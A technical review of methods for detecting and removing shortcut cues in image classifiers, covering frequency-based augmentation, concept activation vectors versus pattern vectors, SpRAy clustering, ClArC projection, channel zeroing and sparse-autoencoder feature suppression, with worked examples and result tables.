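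Images with added waves look so unnatural that they disturb the averages in a network's normalization layers. Vaish and colleagues therefore gave them separate normalization statistics and trained on the average of two losses, one for ordinary images and one for images with waves. This doubles the computation. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 46.2% on corrupted ImageNet images and from 75.6% to 76.5% on clean ones.

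They measured robustness and did not test for frequency shortcuts. I doubt that random waves would stop a classifier from relying on a stripe that marks one class, because a random wave rarely matches the stripe's frequency and direction. Adding that stripe to random images of every class would work, but someone would have to know which stripe to add.

Another approach uses the dominant frequency maps themselves. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, train a network, compute a map for every class, and then train a new network on images filtered with the wrong map:

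x̂ = F⁻¹[ F(x) · M_k ]

Here x belongs to class i, and M_k is the map of a randomly chosen different class k, with 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the rest. The filtered image keeps the label i. If the network had learned that certain frequencies mean "truck", it now trains on images of ships and frogs that contain only those frequencies. On CIFAR-10, filtering half of the training images raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 77.5% to 81.4% and left its accuracy on clean ones at about 92%. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, reached 83.5% on corrupted images by itself, and the two methods together reached 84.6%.

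These results measure robustness, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the shortcut test on the new networks. The search that produces the maps uses test images to rank frequencies, so a little information about the test set may have leaked into training.

He and colleagues chose the changes by looking at the network as it trains. Their method has two modules, and both keep the phase. The module for low frequencies computes the mean μ and the variance σ of the amplitudes in a central block of the spectrum, separately for each channel. It then shifts both:

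μ′ = μ + d_μ · Σ_μ
σ′ = σ + d_σ · Σ_σ

Σ_μ and Σ_σ measure how much these statistics vary between the images in a batch, so the shifts are proportional to natural variation. The factors d_μ and d_σ move from their starting values, over five steps, in the direction that increases the network's loss. The method then rescales the amplitudes in the block to match the new statistics, much as AdaIN rescales a layer's channels.

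A network that can no longer depend on low frequencies may turn to faint patterns in the high ones, so the other module deletes frequencies anywhere in the spectrum. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each amplitude, rescales the gradients to run from 0 to 1, and sets an amplitude to zero if its rescaled gradient is larger than a random number between 0 and 1. It therefore deletes the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive most often. When trained on one of the four PACS styles and tested on the others, a network with both modules averaged 67.9% accuracy, compared with 46.1% without correction and 59.1% with FACT.

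### What happened to the shortcuts

A model that becomes more accurate on unfamiliar images may still rely on a frequency shortcut. Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated their test on ResNet-18 trained with three kinds of augmentation. Each table cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, on images filtered to keep only the class's dominant frequencies.

| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
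|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 80% / 11.8% | 54% / 18.9% | 80% / 3.6% |
| AutoAugment | 26% / 0.9% | 18% / 6.2% | 22% / 0.7% |
| AugMix | 16% / 0.7% | 88% / 24.4% | 34% / 2.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 6% / 0.2% | 6% / 6.2% | 98% / 54.7% |

Training on stylized images removed the zebra shortcut, but the network then classified more than half of the other classes' filtered images as Siamese cats. AugMix also weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) reports the same kind of trade-off between other shortcuts. Only AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of color and geometric changes, weakened all three shortcuts, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92.0% to 86.2%.

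The larger ResNet-50 relied less on the zebra frequencies but learned a shortcut for airliners. A vision transformer recognized 92% of container ships from frequencies that the search selected for a ResNet-18 trained on stylized images, which suggests that these shortcuts come largely from the data.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a shortcut can make a network seem to generalize better than it does. They built a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions in which each ImageNet-10 class has a relative, such as tabby cats for Siamese cats. The network trained on stylized images scored highest, at 48.7%, compared with 36.7% for the plain network. But when the images were filtered to keep only the Siamese cat frequencies, it labeled 93% of the tabbies and 74% of everything else as cats. The test is less convincing for zebras because it counts "zebra" as the right answer for a horse.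 A network that gives another answer because the animal has no stripes is using good evidence.

To compare methods, He and colleagues averaged the two rates over all ten classes. Their figures for the plain network, AugMix and stylized images match the averages of Wang and colleagues' results. They did not include AutoAugment, but its average can be calculated from the same published results.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate |
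|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Amplitude mixing (FACT) | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| He and colleagues, low-frequency module only | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| He and colleagues, deletion module only | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| He and colleagues, both modules | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| AutoAugment | 7.2% | 1.1% |

He et al. conclude that earlier augmentations make networks use more frequency shortcuts. The table only partly supports this, because false positive rates rose but true positive rates fell slightly. The two modules seem to need to be used together, since either one alone roughly doubled the false positive rate. Their combination was the only method in the comparison that lowered both rates.

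AutoAugment lowered both rates much further, though some of the drop may reflect a weaker network that is worse at recognizing every class once most of the frequencies are removed. All of these figures come from the older search, which missed the shortcut for oxen, so they can show that a particular shortcut weakened but not that the network has none left. He and colleagues say that the reliability of the measure still needs study.

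### Uneven removal as a new cue

Suppose the faint stripes appear only in images of class A, and somebody deletes the coefficients at (0, 20) and (0, −20) from those images. This removes the stripes, but class A images now have an amplitude of exactly zero at that frequency, while class B images keep their natural amplitude. A network can learn to recognize class A by the missing frequency. Deleting both coefficients from every image in both classes removes this difference and discards very little of the evidence.

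*SilverLining*, a 2026 method that cleans a dataset before training, looks for cues in patches of the image and in patches of its spectrum, and applies the same kind of correction to all classes. A small network learns which patches reveal the shortcut. On chest X-rays where the healthy images were brighter and the pneumonia images darker, this network concentrated on the coefficient at (0, 0), which represents the average brightness.

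For the spectrum, the method blends the selected frequencies with those of a reference image that lacks the cue:

new content = β · (original content) + (1 − β) · (reference content)

with β = 0.95. *Supplementary Material for SilverLining* explains that setting the frequencies to zero would leave visible damage after the inverse transform. Taken literally, though, this blend would leave 95% of the faint stripes in place. The supplement's histograms nonetheless show the brightness of the two classes moving toward each other, so either a small change is enough or the blending is stronger than β suggests.

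In one experiment, 95% of the training images of animals carried a shortcut and the test images had none. These are the AUCs:

| Training | Cue in image patches | Cue in the spectrum | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Brightness jitter | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Masking the suspicious patches | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |
| SilverLining | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

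Plain masking recovered much less than SilverLining's correction, which is consistent with the masks themselves becoming a cue. Most of the gain from brightness jitter was on the spectral cue, and jitter doesn't require finding the cue first. On chest X-rays from a different institution, SilverLining raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.77. Cleaning 10,000 images took under five minutes, compared with about 14 minutes for training the classifier, and the cleaned images can be reused.

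The choice of reference image can bring the unevenness back. In one passage of the supplement, the reference comes from the same class as the image, and in another it comes from a different class. With only two classes, using a different class would mix a little of class B into every image of class A and vice versa, adding a small pattern that depends on the class. Drawing references at random from all classes would avoid this. In every case, the references have to be images without the cue, so someone must first identify which images have it.

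## Finding the artifact direction in a network's activations

Corrections inside the network need the same annotation, a yes-or-no label for whether each image has the cue. They assume that the cue moves a layer's activations in roughly the same direction for every image, so one vector can describe the shift.

The brightened X-rays show what this means in the first layer, where brightening turns a filter's output x into 0.7x plus a constant. The constant is 76.5s, where s is the sum of the filter's weights, so the output shifts by

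76.5s − 0.3x

The first part is the same for every image, so it gives the shift a common direction, while the second depends on what is in the image. A filter that measures overall lightness has a large s, so brightening raises its output almost everywhere. An edge filter has s = 0, so brightening only weakens its response. In deeper layers, we have to measure how much of the shift is common to all images.

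### Classifier weights and pattern vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of the common direction. Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how much a concept such as stripes contributes to a prediction such as "zebra". They collected a layer's activations a for examples with and without the concept, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier computes w · a + b, and its weights w serve as the direction. Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two sets.

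A pattern vector comes from the same data by a different route. Let t be 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the others. For each activation separately, compute

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

The direction h is the slope of the line that best predicts the activation from the label, whereas the classifier predicts the label from the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) shows that with yes-or-no labels, h is the average activation vector of the images with the cue minus the average of those without it.

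Two activations are enough to show that the methods can disagree. Let a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, where n is noise unrelated to the artifact:

| Artifact t | Noise n | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels the noise, so the weights (1, −1) recover t perfectly. But adding the artifact to an image changes only a₁, so the artifact direction is (1, 0). The pattern vector gives this direction because the average activation is (0, 0) without the artifact and (1, 0) with it. The cosine of the angle between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, on a scale where identical directions give 1 and perpendicular ones give 0.

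The difference matters when someone uses the vector. A network whose output is a₁ + a₂ has zero sensitivity along (1, −1), yet its output rises by 1 whenever the artifact appears. Pahde and colleagues construct an example of the opposite error, in which a classifier ignores the concept but seems sensitive to it when they measure along the classifier weights. This apparent sensitivity depends on the direction of the noise.

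Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a classifier trained on brain recordings can put a large weight on a sensor that picks up none of the signal, because that sensor helps to cancel noise in other sensors. The weights can therefore mislead a surgeon who needs to know where the activity originates to decide which brain tissue to remove.

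In a neural network, the "noise" includes everything about an image other than the cue. Its effect on the weights depends on how much of it the activations share. If a₁ and a₂ each also had independent noise as strong as n, the best weights would be (1, −0.5) and the cosine would rise to 0.89.

An activation's scale also affects the weight a classifier gives it. If a₁ were 1,000 times larger, the artifact would move it 1,000 times as far, but a classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights) would give it only a thousandth of the weight. The pattern vector's entry for a₁ would correctly be 1,000 times larger. Rescaling all activations to a similar range beforehand reduces this problem for classifiers, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip that step.

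### Testing the direction

When experimenters can add the cue themselves, they can check a vector directly. Dreyer and colleagues put each image x through the network with and without the cue, and recorded the shift in activations Δa(x). They then computed two scores for a vector h:

sample-wise alignment = average over images of cos(h, Δa(x))
overall alignment = cos(h, average over images of Δa(x))

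They used three cues: the brightened X-rays, the message hidden in skin images, and a timestamp on ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16, the overall alignment was above 90% for pattern vectors and below 60% for vectors from linear classifiers fitted with SVMs or with ridge, lasso or logistic regression. The results for two other architectures were similar.

Dreyer and colleagues also drew heatmaps of the pixels that contribute to each vector. For brightness and the hidden message, all the vectors highlighted the cue about equally well, so a convincing heatmap doesn't guarantee a good direction.

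A high overall alignment, such as this 90%, is close to guaranteed when experimenters add a cue to randomly chosen images of one class and there are enough images. The difference between the average activations of images with and without the cue then estimates the average shift, and overall alignment compares the difference with that same shift. A high score is not guaranteed for naturally occurring cues, because the images that carry them may differ in other ways.

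Overall alignment can also be perfect when no single image moves in the direction of the vector. If the cue shifts half of the images by (1, 1) and the other half by (1, −1), the average shift is (1, 0). The vector (1, 0) then has an overall alignment of 1 but a sample-wise alignment of 0.71. The sample-wise score is the better test of the premise. Dreyer and colleagues found that it was generally lower than the overall score, partly because the cue barely changed some images, such as dark photographs with a black timestamp. Pattern vectors often scored twice as high as the others on the sample-wise score too.

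Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, with timestamps, brightness and a synthetic set of birds. Pattern vectors were closer to the true direction at every layer. SVM weights were better at detecting whether an image had the concept, which is what an SVM is trained to do.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that ridge regression gives half the pattern vector, and so the same direction, when both sets have equal numbers of examples and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. The regression-based vectors in Dreyer and colleagues' test probably did badly because the settings that best separate the examples are not those that give the right direction.

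### Choosing the images to compare

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) derives the difference of averages as the single shift that best turns the clean images of a class into images with the artifact. The images must all come from one class because a shortcut is correlated with the label. In a mixed set, images with and without the cue would mostly come from different classes, so the difference of averages would also include the difference between those classes.

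Suppose that the cue moves the activations by (1, 0), that belonging to class B instead of class A moves them by (0, 2), and that the cue is present in 98% of class B and 2% of class A. With equally large classes, the difference of averages over all images is

(1, 0) + (0.98 − 0.02) · (0, 2) = (1, 1.92)

This vector points mostly along the real evidence, and its cosine with the cue direction is only 0.46. Removing it would harm the task more than it would weaken the shortcut. Within class B alone, the difference between images with and without the cue is (1, 0), provided that the images are otherwise alike.

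The price of using one class is a shortage of examples. In Delzer and Bender's training sets of 800 images, only 8 of the 400 images in each class go against the correlation. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the pattern vector, which measures its random error, as

Σ₀/n₀ + Σ₁/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of images without and with the cue, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of their activations. If the two covariances are equal, a split of 8 and 392 gives about 13 times the variance of an even split of the same 400 images. If every image of every class follows the correlation, no class contains both kinds of image and the method can't be used at all.

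**Cues with no "absent" state.** Every stained slide has some color, so no slide lacks the cue the way an image can lack a timestamp. Delzer and Bender had to choose arbitrarily which hospital's tint counted as the artifact, and they treated the choice as a setting to tune. Swapping the labels reverses the pattern vector but doesn't change the line it defines. The choice still affects corrections that move images toward the average of the "absent" group.

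They also turned continuous cues into two categories. In Squares, backgrounds just below and just above half brightness get opposite labels. Using measured brightness as t in the formula cov(a, t)/var(t) would avoid this cutoff, although Pahde and colleagues leave directions for non-binary labels to future work. The tints of two hospitals differ along one direction, but those of three hospitals can differ along two, in which case a single vector would miss part of the cue.

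Schnoor and colleagues warn that a CAV depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it, and that researchers often choose the examples without it rather arbitrarily, sometimes even using random noise. To show the worst case, they attacked the sensitivity test. By manipulating the vector for a single layer of a ResNet-18, they could push the measured sensitivity of chosen classes toward positive or negative without changing the network.

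Taking the clean images from the same class makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't remove the problem. Some of Delzer and Bender's images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. If that hospital supplies the "absent" examples, the vector points away from black bars as well as from the hospital's tint.

### Getting labels by clustering explanations

For some cues the labels are easy to get. Hospital records usually show where a slide comes from, and a program can compute an image's average brightness. For a cue that nobody has identified yet, the usual tool is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the images of a class by how the network classifies them:

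1. Compute a heatmap for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts from the class score and works backward, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same.
2. Link each heatmap r_i to its nearest neighbors r_j with strength exp(−‖r_i − r_j‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance.
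3. Use the links to calculate a few coordinates for each image, so that strongly linked images end up close together. These are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link strengths.
4. Cluster the images by these coordinates.
5. Look at each cluster and decide whether its images share a spurious cue.

Heatmaps usually hide color shortcuts, as Stammer and colleagues showed with their digits. SpRAy can avoid this by keeping separate heatmaps for the red, green and blue channels, or by using the relevance of a deeper layer's channels, where overlapping cues may separate.

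Anders and colleagues tested the first option on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, coloring 20% of the images of one digit for each network and leaving the rest white. They then colored every validation image to see which networks had learned the shortcut. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from about 98% to below 30%, and SpRAy's clusters were clearly separate. For 8, the network often mistook colored digits for eights, but SpRAy did not detect this. For 1, the clusters were well separated, although the color did comparatively little harm.

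When ImageNet classes were ranked by how well their clusters separated, high-ranking classes often contained artifacts, but so did some of the lowest-ranking ones. A person still has to judge whether each cluster reflects an artifact. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters were ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third, pictures of men's bare upper bodies, reflected a shortcut.

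Delzer and Bender's test was harder because so few images went against the correlation. They used two versions of each dataset, one in which the cue tracked both classes, as in the example above, and one in which it was evenly split in class A and nearly constant in class B. They measured how many cue labels were right in each group that SpRAy identified, and the table gives the lowest figure for any group.

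| Dataset | Cue | Cue tracks both classes | Cue constant in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| Camelyon17 | stain color | 72.7%, one class only | 64.5% |
| CelebA, smiling | opacity of an added watermark | 20.0% | no usable labels |
| CelebA, blond hair | gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |

In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped the images with black bars instead of separating the two tints, and in CelebA it often grouped faces by background color instead of by gender. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their labels.

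Random labeling errors shorten a pattern vector but don't change its direction. In the second version of Camelyon17, SpRAy's labels for the healthy class were right for 71.3% of one group and 64.5% of the other. Random errors at these rates would shrink the difference of averages to 0.713 + 0.645 − 1 ≈ 36% of its true length. Errors that correlate with another feature, such as black bars, are more harmful because that feature becomes part of the vector.

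### Choosing the layer

A cue may have a clean direction in one layer of a network but not in another. Researchers often choose a late layer because later layers represent more abstract concepts. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer for all their cues.

Such a layer can be very large. In VGG-16 it has 100,352 activations for a standard input, from 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. Dreyer and colleagues also tried reducing each channel to its mean or its maximum over the grid, and Delzer and Bender tuned this choice as another setting. The mean seems suited to a color cast, which affects every position, and the maximum to a small object that can appear anywhere.

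Simple cues may be easier to find in earlier layers than in late ones. Anders and colleagues found that a gray border and watermark on mountain-bike photographs separated best at the input, while bare upper bodies separated best several layers in. For Squares, Delzer and Bender got clearer groups of bright and dark backgrounds from a middle layer than from the second-to-last one. For stain color, though, one of the last two layers usually worked best.

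The most direct comparison of diffuse and localized cues comes from the linear classifiers, or probes, that Boland and colleagues attached to intermediate layers of ResNet-18s. The networks were trained to detect collapsed lungs, with or without an artificial cue that always accompanied the disease. Noise made the probes overconfident in the earliest layers, while small squares did so mainly in later ones. Each probe takes the average of every channel in its layer as input. Its confidence is |p − 0.5| summed over the test images, where p is the probability it gives the disease.

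Other datasets and architectures gave similar patterns. The probes measure how early in the network a simple classifier can predict the diagnosis, not whether the cue shifts every image's activations in the same direction. They can therefore guide which layers to try, but the alignment test still has to confirm the choice.

Boland and colleagues' correction doesn't require choosing a layer. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the cue, here a fifth of the data, and then a "student" network on the rest. They train the student to predict the labels and to match the teacher's probe outputs at several depths. To measure the remaining bias, they compare how often the student recognizes the disease in images that fit the correlation and in images that break it. A gap of 0 means the cue makes no difference.

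When the cue accompanied the disease in 95% of cases, the gap for noise on skin images fell from 0.96 with ordinary training to 0.08. On chest X-rays, it fell from 0.94 to 0.37 for noise and from 0.91 to 0.09 for a square in a fixed place. Noise was harder to correct on X-rays, again perhaps because it destroys texture. The method needs no artifact direction and no cue labels for the student's images, but someone must assemble a clean set for the teacher by recognizing the cue or knowing a source of images without it.

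## Class artifact compensation: adding the artifact or projecting it out

If a cue looks the same in every image, a network can't use it to tell classes apart. Anders and colleagues introduced class artifact compensation (ClArC), which applies this idea to activations by giving every input the same activation along the artifact direction in one layer.

### The formula

Let a be a layer's activations for some input, and let v be the artifact direction, divided by its own length so that its length is 1. The product v · a then measures how far a extends along v. Now pick a reference point z and look for the vector that extends as far along v as z does and is otherwise as close to a as possible. The shortest way there is to move along v alone:

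h(a) = a + (v · z − v · a) v

Anders and colleagues write the same thing with matrices:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ) a + vvᵀ z

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix vvᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies along v, and I − vvᵀ keeps the rest. In words, the formula sets the component along v to a fixed value and leaves the rest of the activations alone.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), a = (3, 5) and z = (2, 1), the component along v is 5.8 for a and 2 for z. Moving a by −3.8 along v makes the two components equal and gives (0.72, 1.96). The component of a along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at −0.6.

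The formula requires v to have length 1, but pattern vectors don't come that way, because their length reflects how far the cue moves the activations. With a vector of length 2, the formula would multiply the original component along v by −3 instead of removing it. The sign of v makes no difference, since it cancels in vvᵀ.

ClArC has two variants, which differ in the choice of z:

- Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses the average of the clean examples, so every input ends up looking as if it had no artifact.
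- Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the average of the examples with the artifact, so inputs of all classes end up looking as if they had it.

A-ClArC's formula leaves images that already have the artifact roughly where they are, whereas adding the pattern vector to every image would push them twice as far.

For a cue such as stain color, the labels "present" and "absent" are arbitrary, and so is the distinction between the two variants. Swapping the labels swaps the two averages, so P-ClArC under one labeling is A-ClArC under the other. Delzer and Bender tested only P-ClArC, partly for this reason.

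### From a tilted boundary to a corrected one

Anders and colleagues explain the method with logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its total score into a probability. In their explanation, some images of one class contain the artifact, and no images of the other class do. For a numerical example, suppose a layer has two activations, e for the real evidence and c for the cue. Clean images of class A are at (e, c) = (1, 0), images of class A with the artifact are at (1, 2), and images of class B are at (−1, 0). A positive score means class A.

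The correct rule is the score e, whose boundary is the vertical line e = 0. But training can lower its loss by also giving c a positive weight, which raises the scores of class A images with the artifact and changes no others. The boundary then tilts, for example to e + c = 0. The tilt can cause errors only on class B images with the artifact, and the training data contains none, so the problem doesn't show up during training.

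| Image | Activations | Tilted score e + c | Score after P-ClArC | Score after A-ClArC, before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A, with artifact | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B, clean | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 1, wrong |
| B, with artifact (not in training) | (−1, 2) | 1, wrong | −1 | 1, wrong |

P-ClArC sets c to 0 for every image, which makes all four scores correct without changing the classifier. This works because the tilted boundary and the correct one cross at c = 0, where the clean images are. Delzer and Bender note that the two boundaries make the same predictions there.

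A-ClArC sets c to 2, where the tilted boundary is far from the correct one, so the classifier labels every class B image as A and has to be retrained. During retraining, the artifact appears in both classes and stops being informative.

It matters that A-ClArC adds the artifact only to randomly chosen inputs during training. If c were always 2, the classifier could keep its weight on c and subtract 2 from the total. The score e + c − 2 would be right for every image that passes through the module, but it would still depend on the cue, and clean images of class A would score −1 if the module were later removed. When both classes contain images with and without the artifact, that solution no longer fits the training data.

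Random application weakens the correlation but doesn't fully remove it. Suppose that 20% of class A has the artifact naturally and the module adds it to a random half of all inputs. Then 60% of class A and 50% of class B have it during retraining, which is nearly balanced. If 98% of class A had it naturally, the figures would be 99% and 50%, and a missing artifact would still be a strong sign of class B.

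### When projection needs retraining too

P-ClArC works without retraining only if the cue is mostly confined to one class. Suppose instead that the cue tracks both classes, so that nearly all of class A is at (e, c) = (1, 2) and nearly all of class B is at (−1, 0). A classifier might then learn the score e + 2c − 2, which gives 3 for class A and −3 for class B. Setting c to 0 lowers class A's score to −1, so the classifier misclassifies nearly all of class A.

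Fixing c at 1, halfway between the two groups, would repair this example because the score would then be e. The usual remedy is to retrain the later layers after inserting the projection. Dreyer and colleagues did so for ten passes through the training data, and Delzer and Bender used average group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop. The claim that no retraining is needed therefore applies to the case that Anders and colleagues started from, not to a dataset of slides from two hospitals with different diagnoses.

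### The procedure in a deep network

In a deep network, the formula becomes an extra layer:

1. Choose a layer l in which the artifact separates well from everything else.
2. Collect that layer's activations for images of one class, with and without the artifact, and compute v and z from them.
3. Insert h between layer l and layer l + 1.
4. Freeze all layers up to l, so that training can't change them.
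5. For P-ClArC, use the network as it is or retrain the later layers. For A-ClArC, retrain the later layers while h acts on random inputs.

Step 4 freezes the earlier layers because v only describes how the cue moved the activations of layer l when v was measured. If the earlier layers kept learning, they might start to encode the cue along another direction, which h doesn't affect. In the example above, the cue would move from c into e, and the network could use the shortcut again even though the module still held c constant.

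The module can also go in front of the first layer and act on the pixels, which leaves no earlier layers to freeze. If a cue adds the same amount to every pixel, the direction v has equal entries everywhere, and h shifts each image's brightness until its average matches that of the reference. This would only partly correct the brightened X-rays, because a constant shift doesn't restore their lost contrast. A direction in a deeper layer might capture the changes in both brightness and contrast, which is one reason to move the correction inside the network.

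### What the formula assumes

The formula needs the cue to have a single direction, v, and also assumes that every other concept the network uses is perpendicular to v. If the direction of some real evidence has a cosine of 0.6 with v, the projection removes the part along v and shrinks the evidence to 0.8 of its length. Delzer and Bender warn that finding a layer where the assumption holds can take a lot of tuning.

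P-ClArC also relies on clean examples barely varying along v, because it gives them all the same value in that direction and so erases any differences between them. In the example, nothing is lost because every clean image already has c = 0. With a cue like background brightness, the method would erase differences between clean images, since images without the "bright" label still range from black to medium gray.

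ClArC also has a problem when there are many classes, because it applies the same correction to every input regardless of class. Yellow may be a coincidence in the photographs for one class but good evidence for another, such as lemons, and ClArC removes it from the lemons too.

These methods need a good estimate of v, and the accuracy of the classifier used to obtain a concept vector is a poor guide to how good that estimate is. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained concept vectors without any examples of the concept, and they detected it almost as well as ordinary ones.

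### How well it worked

Anders and colleagues tested ClArC on their colored digits, ImageNet photographs, ISIC skin images, and Adience face photographs. They report that it significantly reduced the networks' reliance on artifacts.

The colored digits are the case closest to a color cast. They also suit the method unusually well. In each network's training data, only some images of a single digit were colored, so that class supplied both colored and white examples, as in the table above. The shortcut had also badly damaged half of the networks, leaving a lot to recover.

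This success is weaker evidence that the methods would work on a cue that tracks every class, and little evidence that they would work on cues whose direction is harder to separate. In a later, much less favorable comparison, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) attached irrelevant patterns to some images of one class. A-ClArC reduced reliance on the pattern but lowered accuracy on images with and without it. In one setting, P-ClArC closed the gap between the two kinds of image only by lowering accuracy on that class to about 17% for both.

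### Switching off color channels

ClArC works with a direction that usually mixes all of a layer's channels. A cruder option is to find the channels that respond most to the cue and set them to zero. Zeroing one channel is the same formula with z = 0 and a v that is 1 for that channel and 0 elsewhere. Zeroing k channels applies the formula k times, once per channel.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, tested this on a color shortcut. They rendered scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. The classifier had to name the shape. It combined a frozen ResNet-50, which describes each image with 2,048 channel averages, and a linear layer that turns these into scores for the three shapes.

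To find the color channels, they trained a second linear classifier to predict the color from the same 2,048 numbers. For each of the three colors, they took the 64 channels with the largest weights. Some channels were selected for more than one color, leaving 175 distinct channels, or 8.5% of the total. They set these to zero at test time and changed nothing else.

| Test images | Original network | 175 color channels set to zero |
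|---|---|---|
| 300 images with the training bias | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| 300 images with balanced colors | 75.7% | 84.3% |

This simple edit raised accuracy on the balanced images by almost nine points without any retraining. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gain as reduced reliance on the shortcut. They also used a tool that describes in words the evidence behind a prediction, and its descriptions shifted from colors to shapes after the edit. The heatmaps highlighted the same regions as before, as expected for a color cue.

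The top row of the table complicates this interpretation. Color gives the right answer for 90% of the biased images, so a network that merely stopped using it should do no better on them, and perhaps worse. But the network improved on them by nearly as much as on the balanced images. The gap between the two rows, a more direct measure of dependence on color, shrank only from 12 points to 11. Perhaps some of the 175 channels were unhelpful to the shape classifier, regardless of their relation to color. Zeroing 175 random channels would help test this.

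The choice of channels can also have the same problem as concept vectors computed from mixed classes. Nearly all blue objects in the training images are cubes, so a classifier for "blue" can put large weights on channels that respond to cubes. Zeroing those channels would remove shape evidence along with the color.

Even with a better choice of channels, suppressing whole channels is an imprecise way to remove color. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found color-selective neurons at every depth, including around 20% of the neurons in deeper layers, and concluded that color is strongly entangled throughout the network. Switching off a channel that responds to red, round objects, for example, removes shape information along with color.

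### Suppressing features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a way of looking for a basis in which the features are less mixed. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations x, expands them into a longer list of hidden values h₁, …, h_H, and reconstructs the original activations as x̂. Its training minimizes the average over images of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |h_j|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes every nonzero hidden value, so the autoencoder learns to describe each image with only a few of them. Researchers hope that each hidden value, usually called a feature, will then represent one recognizable thing.

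Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use this to remove a shortcut from a finished classifier:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the second-to-last layer.
2. Take a small set of images with labels for whether the shortcut is present, and compute the correlation between each feature and that label.
3. Set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero.
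4. Reconstruct the activations from the remaining features and pass them to the original, unchanged last layer.

With a linear decoder, zeroing an autoencoder feature subtracts that feature's direction multiplied by its current value, so nothing is subtracted from images where the feature is inactive. In contrast, P-ClArC moves every input to the same value along v, including inputs that never had the cue. However, the autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and every image passes through it, so it introduces some error even for clean images.

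Ahsan and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and on skin images in which half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones had a colored bandage. They compared it with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer using the same number of images from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labeled images per group.

| Dataset and network | No correction | DFR, 25 | Autoencoder, 25 | DFR, 200 | Autoencoder, 200 |
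|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Skin images, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

The method's advantage is that it needs few labels. On skin images with ResNet-50, it did as well with 25 labeled images per group as with 200, while DFR with 25 was worse than no correction. The results are weaker for AlexNet, an older network. DFR was better on Waterbirds with either 25 or 200 images per group, and training on a balanced subset of the data reached 72.1% with 200. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the method is most consistent when particular features clearly encode the shortcut.

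Labels from a single class were nearly enough. With 25 benign images with bandages and 25 without, ResNet-50 reached 74.3% in the worst group. This matters for rare diseases, where there may be almost no malignant images with the cue.

On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy stayed nearly constant until more than 70% of the features were set to zero. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable separation between shortcut and evidence. It may also mean that the classifier needs only a small part of the features the autoencoder extracts.

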